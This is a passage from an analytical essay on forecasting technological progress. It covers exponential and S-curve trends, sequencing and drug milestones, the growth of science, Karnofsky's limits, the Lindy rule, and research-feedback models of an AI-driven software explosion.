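| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | jet | 976 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | jet, working partly as a ramjet | 3,530 |

The airspeed record rose by about 5% a year with propellers and 4% a year with jets. Propellers lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound, and the fastest piston-engined plane today is only about 13% faster than the fastest one in 1939. Someone who predicted that propeller planes would level off was right, but jets kept the record rising at nearly the same rate for another 37 years. At top speed, the SR-71's engines already worked partly like ramjets, the next method, which have no compressor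 and rely on the aircraft's own speed to squeeze the incoming air.

Nobody has beaten the 1976 record in fifty years, although faster kinds of propulsion exist. The rocket-powered X-15 reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. In 2004 the uncrewed X-43A used a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic, to fly at around 11,000 km/h for about ten seconds. Both needed a bomber to carry them up, so neither counts for this record. A successor technology was available, but few people had a use for an ordinary aircraft that fast, and even supersonic passenger flights were discontinued.

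### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

Kurzweil and Modis both chose their examples. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected every cost record they could find, covering 66 technologies, and tested a simple exponential forecast on the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. At each point in a record, they estimated the trend from the previous few years, extended it by up to 20 years and compared the result with the actual costs. This gave more than 6,000 forecasts.

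In their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The average squared error then grows in proportion to:

τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. With m = 5, the sum is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error grows with the square root of the sum, so it is about three times as large. The actual errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but they were larger overall because good and bad years tended to come in runs.

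Some trends were far more reliable than others. By this formula, the typical error in a ten-year forecast is a factor of about 2.4 either way for transistors but about 35 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable.

These results support the exponential view fairly well. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts also improved when Farmer and Lafond used more years of history, up to 16, whereas on an S-curve old data would be misleading. However, progress was slightly slower than forecast beyond about 11 years, as one would expect if some of these technologies were flattening, though few of the records are long enough to be sure. The sample also leaves out 13 technologies without a clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose, so we can learn little from it about how often a new technology fails to improve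 at all.

Forecasts of technological progress based on a product's total production are not much better than forecasts based on time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two and finds that they usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Steps and waits

Sood and Tellis (2005) studied 14 technologies and found that most did not follow a single S-curve. Performance stayed flat for years, jumped, and stayed flat again. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for so long that arc-discharge lamps overtook them. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lamps improved sharply and retook the lead. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a forecasting model called Step And Wait on this pattern in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, as an alternative to smooth curves such as Moore's law and the Gompertz curve.

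Almost anyone would have taken twenty flat years for the top of an S-curve. This is a problem for Modis, because a method that seems exhausted may later start improving again. It is also a problem for Kurzweil's sequence, in which each new paradigm permanently replaces the old one.

Farmer and Lafond's cost records look much smoother than this, with little sign of unusually large jumps. The two findings are compatible if one measures cost and the other measures performance. A lamp can get cheaper every year as factories grow and competitors cut prices, even if nobody makes a brighter one.

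### Successive sequencing methods

Since cost records began, DNA sequencing has had one clear change of method, when second-generation machines replaced the Sanger method, which dates from 1977. The cost fell much faster during the change, and afterwards it fell more slowly than it had before.

A forecaster who extended the Sanger trend in October 2007 would have expected a genome to cost about $15,000 by May 2022, almost 30 times the real figure of $525. One who extended the faster trend in October 2011 would have expected it to cost a small fraction of a cent. Both had good data, but the first did not foresee a new method, and the second mistook the rapid fall in cost that a new method caused for the normal pace.

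With only one handover, no one can tell whether the gaps between sequencing methods are getting shorter or longer. Newer machines that read very long stretches of DNA might count as a second handover. They helped researchers finish the last 8% of the human genome in 2022, most of it repetitive sequences that could not be pieced together from short fragments. But their main advantage was not price, so the advance hardly shows on a chart of cost per genome.

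### Successive types of drug

Most drugs are small molecules, which chemists make and patients can often swallow. Aspirin, from 1899, is one of the earliest modern examples. In 1986 American regulators approved the first antibody drug, a large protein that attaches to a chosen target. In 2017 they approved the first treatment in which doctors take out a patient's immune cells, engineer them to attack a cancer and put them back. Casgevy, which treats inherited blood disorders, became the first approved gene-editing treatment in 2023.

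We have good reason to distrust any argument that rests on the spacing of milestones, because two reasonable lists can show different trends. The gaps between these four milestones are 87, 31 and 6 years, which looks like strong acceleration. Adding insulin from animals (1922), insulin from engineered bacteria (1982) and the first drug made of a short strand of DNA-like material (1998) makes the gaps 23, 60, 4, 12, 19 and 6 years, with no obvious trend.

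New types of drug also mostly add to the old ones instead of replacing them. Antibodies reach some targets that small molecules struggle with, but they generally cannot get inside cells, so they miss others that small molecules reach easily. Cell therapies have worked best in blood cancers. If each type makes its own group of diseases treatable and then slowly runs out of new uses, the total is a sum of S-curves, and a steady supply of new types gives steady progress rather than exponential growth. That fits the steady approvals up to 2010 quite well, since other drugs took over as antibiotics and antidepressants flattened. Eroom's law continued for another two decades after antibodies arrived.

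Gene editing could turn out differently, because the same delivery system can in principle carry instructions for many mutations. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing drug that researchers had designed in about six months for his specific mutation. If developers can reuse most of the design, safety testing and manufacturing for the next mutation, each treatment will make later ones cheaper, and the gains will start to multiply. If regulators and manufacturers have to start again each time, gene editing will only add one more S-curve to the earlier ones.

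## Whether we are early and how far off the limits are

A technology is early if it is far below its ceiling, like the logistic curve at level 1 out of 100. A method such as gene editing can be new in a field that has already made most of its gains, so anyone who claims that biology is still early has to specify a ceiling. People who disagree about whether a technology is early often have different ceilings in mind.

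The ceiling of a method is the most it can achieve, such as the top speed of a propeller plane. The ceiling of a field, such as the longest healthy life that medicine could give people, is the most that any method could achieve, including methods nobody has invented yet. The ceiling of technology as a whole depends on how many people and how much energy and matter are available. Doctors in rich countries have come close to the ceiling for preventing infant deaths, but nobody knows how far medicine as a whole is from its ceiling.

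### Long-lived animals

Amodei argues that human lifespans cannot be at a theoretical limit, because some turtles live for 200 years. This is good evidence that an animal's body can last that long. But a turtle's whole body evolved for a long life, and doctors would have to extend the lives of people whose bodies are already built. An example from nature can also show that something is possible without showing when people could achieve it or what it would cost. For thousands of years, people could see from birds that flight was possible, but they couldn't use birds to predict when humans would fly or how much it would cost.

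Amodei also cites some existing drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, so treatment can raise the limit in at least one mammal. However, rats live only a few years, and drugs that add months to their lives may not add decades to human lives. Results in animals have also often failed to predict results in patients.

He also calls a lifespan of 150 years "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. Another doubling would reach 150, but it would add 75 years, whereas the last century added 35. Record life expectancy has historically risen by three months a year, and at that pace 75 years would take three centuries. Amodei accepts that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths and that slowing ageing would need different treatments. He is therefore extending a trend produced by a method that can add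 few more years, and his forecast depends on a new one.

### Discoveries that came late

CRISPR suggests another reason to think biology is early. Biologists had known about it for 25 years before they saw that they could use it to edit genes, so they may be overlooking other discoveries that existing knowledge allows. Amodei thinks there are hundreds. The same few researchers often make several major discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than luck. Many successes also began as small projects that few people thought promising. He also believes most discoveries do not depend on one another, so biologists could make many of them at once.

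A discovery looks easier in hindsight than it was. Part of those 25 years may have gone into learning what CRISPR does, which researchers had to know before they could think of a use for it. Researchers who make several discoveries may have better laboratories and more money as well as more skill.

If discoveries become possible as fast as biologists make them, the number waiting to be made is roughly the yearly rate of discovery multiplied by the average wait (Little's law in queueing theory). At Amodei's rate of about one major discovery a year, an average wait of 25 years would mean about 25 waiting at any time. For there to be hundreds, the average wait would have to be hundreds of years, or discoveries would have to become possible much faster than biologists make them.

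CRISPR is a poor guide to the average delay between a discovery becoming possible and someone making it. People cite it because the wait was long, which suggests that most waits are shorter. But lists of delays leave out discoveries that nobody has made yet, including any that have been possible for a long time.

### Unexplored proteins and drug targets

Biologists have not examined most of what they could. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible proteins just 100 amino acids long. The AlphaFold Database holds about 2.4 × 10⁸ predicted structures, for proteins of all lengths. Many drug targets are also unused. Noema's *The humility of bioscientists* (2026) adds that leading researchers such as Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, know how little they understand of biology's complexity.

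All of this makes it very unlikely that biologists will run out of things to try. It does not make useful results cheap. If a share p of the candidates is useful and each test costs c dollars, a random search costs on average:

c/p dollars per useful result

The number of candidates does not appear in this formula. If one protein in a trillion did something useful, there would be 10¹¹⁸ useful proteins of 100 amino acids, far more than anyone could use. But a laboratory that had to order a separate gene for each test, at nine cents a base, would pay $27 per gene and about $27 trillion to find one useful protein.

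A better search method lowers the cost of each discovery without changing the size of the space. If design software raised the hit rate from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, the laboratory would need a billion times fewer tests per hit. The cost can also rise while the space stays the same size, if researchers search the most promising region first. The number of possible drug molecules was the same in 2010 as in 1950, but research spending per new drug rose about a hundredfold.

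The unexplored space is therefore good evidence that the field's limits are far off, but we need hit rates and costs to judge how fast biologists can approach them.

### De Solla Price and the supply of scientists

The best-known argument that growth must soon end concerns science as a whole. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1965) reported that the numbers of scientists and papers had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, a rise of nearly a millionfold. He attributed this growth to old papers producing new ones. Each paper receives about one citation a year, and a new paper cites about 12 others, so the number of papers grows by about a twelfth, or 8%, each year.

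The supply of people eventually limits such growth. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) quotes a passage on this from Price's *Little Science, Big Science*. The number of scientists and engineers had already grown 100,000-fold, to a couple of percent of the American workforce. Another 100-fold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". Price concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away.

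If scientists are 2% of the workforce, their number can double only 5.6 more times before every worker is a scientist, which takes 56 to 85 years at the old rate. So although science was early by level, at 2% of its ceiling, about three-quarters of its doublings were already over. The same pattern holds for any exponential that approaches a ceiling, so being at only 2% of the limit doesn't mean that most of the period of growth is still ahead.

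De Solla Price thought the slowdown had already begun. *Science's Go-Go Growth*, in The Scientist, quotes him wondering whether the long expansion had been "a sort of adolescent stage". In the 1965 paper, he wrote that the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old growth rate since about 1950. He expected a virtual breakdown 30 to 45 years later, between 1980 and 1995.

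The count of papers did not break down. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four large databases and estimated how fast the total number of publications had grown in each period:

| Period | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

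Growth has been faster since 1952 than in the 70 years before. In the life sciences, the post-war growth rate is 4.79%. An exponential curve fits the whole record better than a logistic curve, although early data could hardly show a distant limit. For the physical and technical sciences, the logistic curve fits slightly better.

Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, call the prediction "perhaps the most stunningly incorrect forecast in the study of science". They attribute science's continued growth to the spread of higher education. More than two-fifths of the world's 19- to 23-year-olds are now enrolled, and their tuition helps pay for the staff who do the research. De Solla Price partly anticipated this, since he expected developing countries to keep the world's growth rate up after the leading countries slowed. Tijssen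 and colleagues find that China's share of papers rose from less than 3% in 2000 to 18% in 2021.

The forecast looks better if one counts researchers instead of papers. According to Tijssen and colleagues, papers roughly tripled between 2000 and 2021, but the number of university researchers in the 47 countries they cover only doubled, growing about 3.3% a year. Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021) reports that the number of scientists worldwide rose 13.7% from 2014 to 2018, which is the same annual rate. Papers grew faster than researchers because the number of papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3 a year, but that ratio has been flat since 2015.

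Growth in the number of scientists has slowed, but it is still limited by the size of the workforce. If researchers were 2% of a workforce of constant size and their number grew by 3.3% a year, every worker would be a researcher in about 120 years. Baker and Powell themselves warn that birthrates are falling in many of the countries that produce the most science.

Others have used the same history to argue that science is early. Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* infers that, if science is growing exponentially, the advances of the past 200 years are only "the tip of the iceberg". But the 90% figure follows from the growth rate alone. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after qualifying, seven-eighths of all scientists in history are alive at any time. This would have been true in 1800 and would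 still be true in the last year before growth stopped.

Papers are also an uncertain measure of progress. Bornmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether more publications mean more usable knowledge. De Solla Price suggested that a field's stature grows only with the logarithm of its number of authors. In that case, three centuries of exponential growth in size brought linear growth in stature.

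### Karnofsky's limit

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky considers how long the world economy could keep growing at 2% a year. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

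Economic value could grow without using more matter if people made better things from the same atoms. Karnofsky answers this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with very generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of the world's output, that a person could have a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is such a person. Growth of 2% a year would still pass that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives about 9,150, but he uses ten times too many seconds in a year.) He concedes that this does not prove such growth impossible, but asks why anyone would expect a trend a couple of centuries old to last that long.

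The argument against endless exponential growth is convincing, but it has almost no bearing on this century. If the economy grows at 2% a year, it will be a little over four times its present size in 2100, still smaller than the ceiling by a factor of about 10⁷⁰. No measurement could distinguish a logistic curve from an exponential that far below the ceiling.

Karnofsky knows that some readers respond with "call me in a few thousand years". In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he replies that he tries to see history as someone billions of years old would, to whom a few thousand years is very short. This is a fair reason to think today's growth is unusual, since at most about 82 centuries could grow as fast, but it doesn't help estimate when that growth will end.

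Faster growth would reach the limit much sooner. If the economy doubled every year, that growth could continue for at most about 250 years. A nearer limit, such as the supply of scientists, could also stop growth first, so the distance to the final limit gives only an upper bound on how long growth can continue.

### The Lindy rule

When forecasters know neither the limit of a trend nor the process behind it, Astral Codex Ten recommends the Lindy rule, which says that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the trend in AI began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the rule's median estimate is that it will last seven more years.

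Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, sets out the mathematics, including an argument by the astrophysicist Richard Gott. Suppose we come across a trend at a random moment of its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If its age is t₀, its total life is T = t₀/u, which is longer than t whenever u is less than t₀/t. Therefore:

P(T > t) = t₀/t

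For a seven-year-old trend, the chance of reaching 14 years is 7/14, or one half, so the median total lifespan is 14 years. The chance of reaching nine years is 7/9, so the chance of ending within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The rule is very imprecise, since its 95% range for how much longer the trend will last runs from nine weeks to 273 years.

This distribution has no finite average. Total durations between 7 and 14 years add 4.9 years to the average, those between 14 and 28 years add another 4.9, and so on for every further doubling. Astral Codex Ten's phrase "on average, another seven years" therefore has to mean the median. The curve (t₀/t)² does give an average of seven more years, but its median is only 2.9 more years, and it gives a 40% chance of an end within two years.

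### What the rule assumes

Gott's argument works only if the present is a typical moment in the trend's life. That is doubtful if people ask how long a trend will last only once it has become spectacular or seems to falter. Gott tested the method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% range.

The rule also depends on our knowing almost nothing about the lifespan in question. Ord shows that it follows from a starting belief that every order of magnitude of lifespan is equally likely, and that it generally fails once we know anything more. Applied to people, it would give a 90-year-old another 90 years and a baby almost none. Over whole lives, such guesses are too high exactly as often as they are too low, but they are far worse than those an insurer could make from a table of death rates.

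Suppose a trend has the same unknown chance of ending every year. Each year it survives is evidence that this chance is low, so our estimate of its remaining life grows even though the trend has not become sturdier. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a version of this with balls drawn from an urn. If each year counts as one draw, his method gives a trend that has lasted seven years a 20% chance of ending in the next two, close to the 22% above.

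Even with these assumptions, the trend's start date is a matter of choice. Astral Codex Ten mentions both 2017 and 2019 and calls the usual date somewhat arbitrary. One could also start in 2023, since METR's measurements show faster doubling from then on.

| Start of the AI trend | Median further years from 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting over 20 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
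| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 31% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 26% |
| 2023 | 3 | 40% | 13% |

The dates also belong to different trends. A forecaster who starts in 2023 is estimating how long the faster doubling will last. If it ended, growth could return to the older rate, but it could also speed up, since "ending" here means only that the trend changes shape. The same choice arises in biology. In October 2011, the rapid fall in sequencing costs was four years old, and the rule would have given a median estimate of four more years. The fall slowed almost at once, though costs kept declining.

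Astral Codex Ten uses the Lindy rule mainly to shift the burden of proof to anyone who says that AI progress will stop before some worrying level. It argues that they should either describe the process that will stop it or explain why the Lindy estimate is not their default. That is reasonable, but someone who is confident of 20 more years of progress has the same burden. Astral Codex Ten also agrees that understanding the process is better than using the rule.

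If economic growth of a few percent a year began about 200 years ago, the rule gives it a 2.4% chance of lasting another 8,200 years. But we know more about growth than its age, and if Karnofsky's argument from the number of atoms is right, the chance is far lower.

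## Progress that speeds up further progress

Better technology can help researchers develop the next technology. It gives them better instruments and can support more researchers, and AI can now do part of their work. If this feedback is strong enough, the growth rate rises and growth becomes hyperbolic.

### The feedback model

Economists often describe the feedback with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

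A' = R^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles annual progress. λ is probably lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. It is positive if past discoveries make the next ones easier, and negative if the next ones are harder because researchers have already made the easy ones.

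Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

A'/A = R^λ·A^(φ−1)

Suppose research effort, R, doubles whenever technology, A, does. In suitable units, R equals A and technology's growth rate is A^(λ+φ−1), which rises over time if λ + φ is greater than 1. In this table, the first doubling takes ten years.

| λ + φ | Years for each doubling | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10, 7.1, 5, 3.5 and so on | hyperbolic, infinite after 34 years |
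| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 and so on | exponential |
| 0.5 | 10, 14, 20, 28 and so on | growth rate falls, with no ceiling |

Progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, each time technology doubles, research effort must rise 41% to maintain the same growth rate. But the doubling in technology also doubles research effort, so growth speeds up.

### When research effort grows on its own

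For most technologies, R depends mainly on budgets and on how many people train as scientists. If effort grows at a rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology settles at:

g = λ·n/(1 − φ)

Steady exponential growth therefore needs ever more researchers. If their number stops rising (n = 0), technology keeps improving, but its growth rate gradually falls towards zero.

The ratio λ/(1 − φ), usually called r, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If φ is below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling in every field they examined. Their estimates imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole. If research effort grows by 4% a year, chips improve by about 20% a year and the economy's productivity rises by a little over 1%.

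So if effort grew exactly in step with technology, progress would accelerate for chips but slow down for the economy. One technology can have explosive feedback even if technology in general does not.

### Population and output over the long run

For most of history, effort may have grown faster than technology. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) assumes that better farming leads to more people instead of richer people, and that every person has some chance of having a useful idea. If land accounts for a third of farm output and labour for the rest, doubling technology lets the same land feed eight times as many people at the old standard of living. The loop can then accelerate with an r as low as one third.

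Kremer tested this with population estimates going back a million years. The population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size until the 20th century, as the model predicts.

He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. On Flinders Island, the population had died out. The five regions rank in the same order by land area, and so probably by original population. The test is clever, but it covers only five regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

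David Roodman extended the approach to world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), adding random shocks to a hyperbolic model and fitting it to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the fitted model, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the model leaves something out, and that the economy is less stable over long periods than a constant growth rate suggests.

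Much of the data behind these fits is guesswork, because economic historians estimate early output largely by multiplying a guessed population by an income near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early figures are too unreliable to show steady acceleration. Without them, most of the evidence comes from the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Growth certainly sped up then, but a single jump in the growth rate explains that about as well as a hyperbola does.

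In 2000, Robin Hanson proposed that economic growth had sped up in jumps, with the economy doubling about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, and growing roughly exponentially between jumps. His account and the hyperbolic one fit the past about equally well but lead to different forecasts. If growth is hyperbolic, its rate should rise continuously, whereas in Hanson's account the rate stays constant until there is another change as large as farming or industry. Two earlier jumps give little basis for predicting when a third will come.

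In either case, the old loop has stopped working. As people grew richer they had fewer children, and world population growth fell from a little over 2% a year in the 1960s to less than 1% today. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced more people to improve it. Research effort kept growing because countries moved a larger share of their workers into research, but that share cannot rise forever.

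The hyperbolic model could apply again if something other than births turned output into research effort. If AI can do research, a company that earns more can buy more chips and use them to run more AI researchers. This is why people who forecast AI are interested in prehistoric population.

### Rates of improvement before and after the 1830s

A second kind of historical evidence comes from individual technologies. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, collected 14 cases and calculated how much each improved in 30 years, the working life of a typical engineer. These are seven of them:

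| Technology | What improved | Period | Gain in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95-fold |
| Steam power | efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold |
| Land transport | speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86-fold |
| Refrigeration | coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5-fold |
| Air transport | speed | 1884–1967 | 10-fold |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | height | 1926–57 | 807-fold |
| Computers | bits divided by time per addition | 1945–70 | a trillion-fold |

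Technologies that began before the 1830s roughly doubled in quality over a working lifetime. After that, each new technology tended to improve faster than the ones before it, and the time needed for a given percentage gain halved about every 25 years. Lienhard concluded that advances in technology had begun to speed up further advances, and linked the change to the rise of research laboratories and professional engineers.

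The choice of measures explains part of this. Clocks and trains have physical limits that a count of bits does not, so it is not surprising that computers improved by a larger factor than locomotives. The records for the recent examples are also short and mostly cover each technology's early years.

Lienhard's line was too steep for later technologies. Extended to 2007, when second-generation sequencing machines were taking over, it predicts that sequencing costs would fall by a factor of 2.7 every three and a half months. At their fastest, costs took about seven months to fall that much, and later they took almost four years. For a technology that began in 2012, when deep learning took off, the line predicts a 2.7-fold gain every 96 days. METR's time horizons take 128 days to grow that much on the fastest trend METR has fitted. New technologies still improve much faster than clocks did,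 but the acceleration Lienhard measured has not continued at the same pace.

Lienhard also found that a technology's growth rate stayed the same once the technology was established, which fits less well with the idea of runaway feedback within one technology. Land transport kept to its slow exponential for more than 160 years, even after research laboratories were invented and aircraft had overtaken it. In these data, progress in one technology speeds up the next one, but none of the 14 technologies accelerated its own progress, which an AI system that improves AI research would do.

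### Philippon's additive growth

The economist Thomas Philippon doubts that productivity growth is even exponential. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he studied total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines do not explain, in 23 countries. Straight lines forecast it better than exponential curves did. Productivity rises by about the same amount each year. Philippon interprets this to mean that new ideas add to what we know rather than multiply it.

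American research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s. If that much extra effort produced only constant gains, φ must be well below zero, and the economy is far from the threshold for acceleration.

One reply is that linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart. If productivity doubles over 70 years, a straight line and an exponential curve with the same end points never differ by more than about 6%. Philippon partly answers this by using many countries and long periods.

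The objection that the straight lines have changed slope is harder to answer. Philippon himself finds a few dates when the yearly gain stepped up, including around 1830 in Britain and 1930 in the United States. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, curves upward overall. Over three centuries, such a series may be closer to an exponential than to a single straight line, and Hanson's jumps would look much the same.

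Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the measure used. In a standard growth model where machines and buildings earn a third of income, output per worker is proportional to productivity raised to the power 1.5, because richer countries also invest more. If productivity grows linearly, living standards therefore rise by a larger amount each year, although their percentage growth rate still falls.

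A sector can also improve exponentially while productivity in the whole economy grows linearly. Chips improved exponentially for decades while American productivity followed Philippon's straight line. As a product gets cheaper, people often spend a smaller share of their money on it, so the sectors that improve slowly come to dominate the average. AI could likewise improve explosively while productivity in building, nursing and farming hardly changes.

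### The returns to software research

Feedback could be especially strong in AI software, since AI systems can write and test software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research and the number of chips then stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which would improve the software further.

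In a simple example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month. After two papers, software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5 months, and keep getting shorter, so infinitely many fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

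The dividing line is r = 1. To estimate r today, one can compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. The research group Epoch AI has done this for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
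| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the range for image recognition, the most relevant case, includes values above and below 1. Forethought raises its best guess to between 1 and 4 because the estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It suggests that each of these might double r. Those adjustments are judgements, and they are a large part of why the range no longer extends below 1.

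The biggest problem is that computing power was growing throughout the period. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. If experiments and researchers matter equally and the number of experiments cannot grow, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 41%. This halves λ, and therefore r. An r of 1.4, high enough for an explosion, would fall to 0.7, at which progress would fizzle out.

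More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Researchers can learn from small experiments too. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Considering all this, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2. That range seems about right given the evidence, and it means nobody knows whether software is above or below the threshold.

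Training a new model can also take months, which might slow each turn of the loop. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train three times as fast and still have a tenfold improvement. This works only if every generation brings gains large enough to divide this way.

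Software can improve a lot in the first year even if r is below 1. If software doubles in the first month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year. If r is 3, from the same start, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about 82 days. Physical limits would bring r down before then, since software on a fixed number of chips cannot improve forever.

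Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Forethought points out that people could keep r at 1 by adding restrictions when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with COVID lockdowns.

### A century of progress in a decade

A software explosion would affect other technologies only if the resulting AI researchers were useful elsewhere. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such researchers would be useful, and that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems could do grows about 25-fold, because each year developers have 2.5 times as many chips to run models on and the models run ten times as efficiently.

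The feedback equation gives the amount of effort their claim requires. Reaching a given level of technology takes a fixed total of R^λ, summed over the years, whatever the value of φ. If human effort would otherwise grow by 4% a year for a century, doing that century's work in ten years would take an average effort about 130 times today's if λ is 1, and about 1,000 times today's if λ is 0.5. If AI effort grew 25-fold a year, it would go from matching the effort of all human researchers to 1,000 times that level in a little over two years.

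Their argument does not depend on r being above 1, because a large enough one-off increase in research effort would compress a century of progress into a decade even if progress slowed afterwards. This makes the argument more robust than the case for a software explosion.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that thinking can substitute for the other inputs to research. A 25-fold yearly rise in AI thinking does not create 25 times as many laboratories or make a clinical trial finish sooner. If experiments limit progress in a field, its effective R grows only as fast as the experiments do. The argument is therefore strongest for mathematics and software, and much less certain for biology.

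### Whether AI progress has already accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested directly for a speed-up. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability. It then judged each curve by how well it predicted the performance of later models not used in the fit, mainly over the following six months.

Epoch's own index of many benchmarks, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a straight line fit the data best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that developers have not trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before the possible acceleration, so a speed-up could be hard to detect.

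A pair of straight lines fit the other three measures best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and have improved two to three times as fast.

If feedback had been driving progress, we would expect a smoothly bending curve to fit the data best. Two straight lines are more consistent with a new method replacing an old one, as when second-generation machines took over DNA sequencing. Epoch AI adds that several bending curves fit individual measures almost as well, so feedback remains possible. The acceleration is also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on them automatically.

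A total can also accelerate without any feedback if its parts grow at different speeds. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. But OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. If Lienhard's technologies could be added up, their total would accelerate in the same way, because each improves at a constant rate and the newer ones improve faster.

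### AI's effect on AI research

More direct evidence comes from inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because the company's AI model, Claude, wrote the code. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity. METR argues in a note that the true gain is plausibly still more than twofold.

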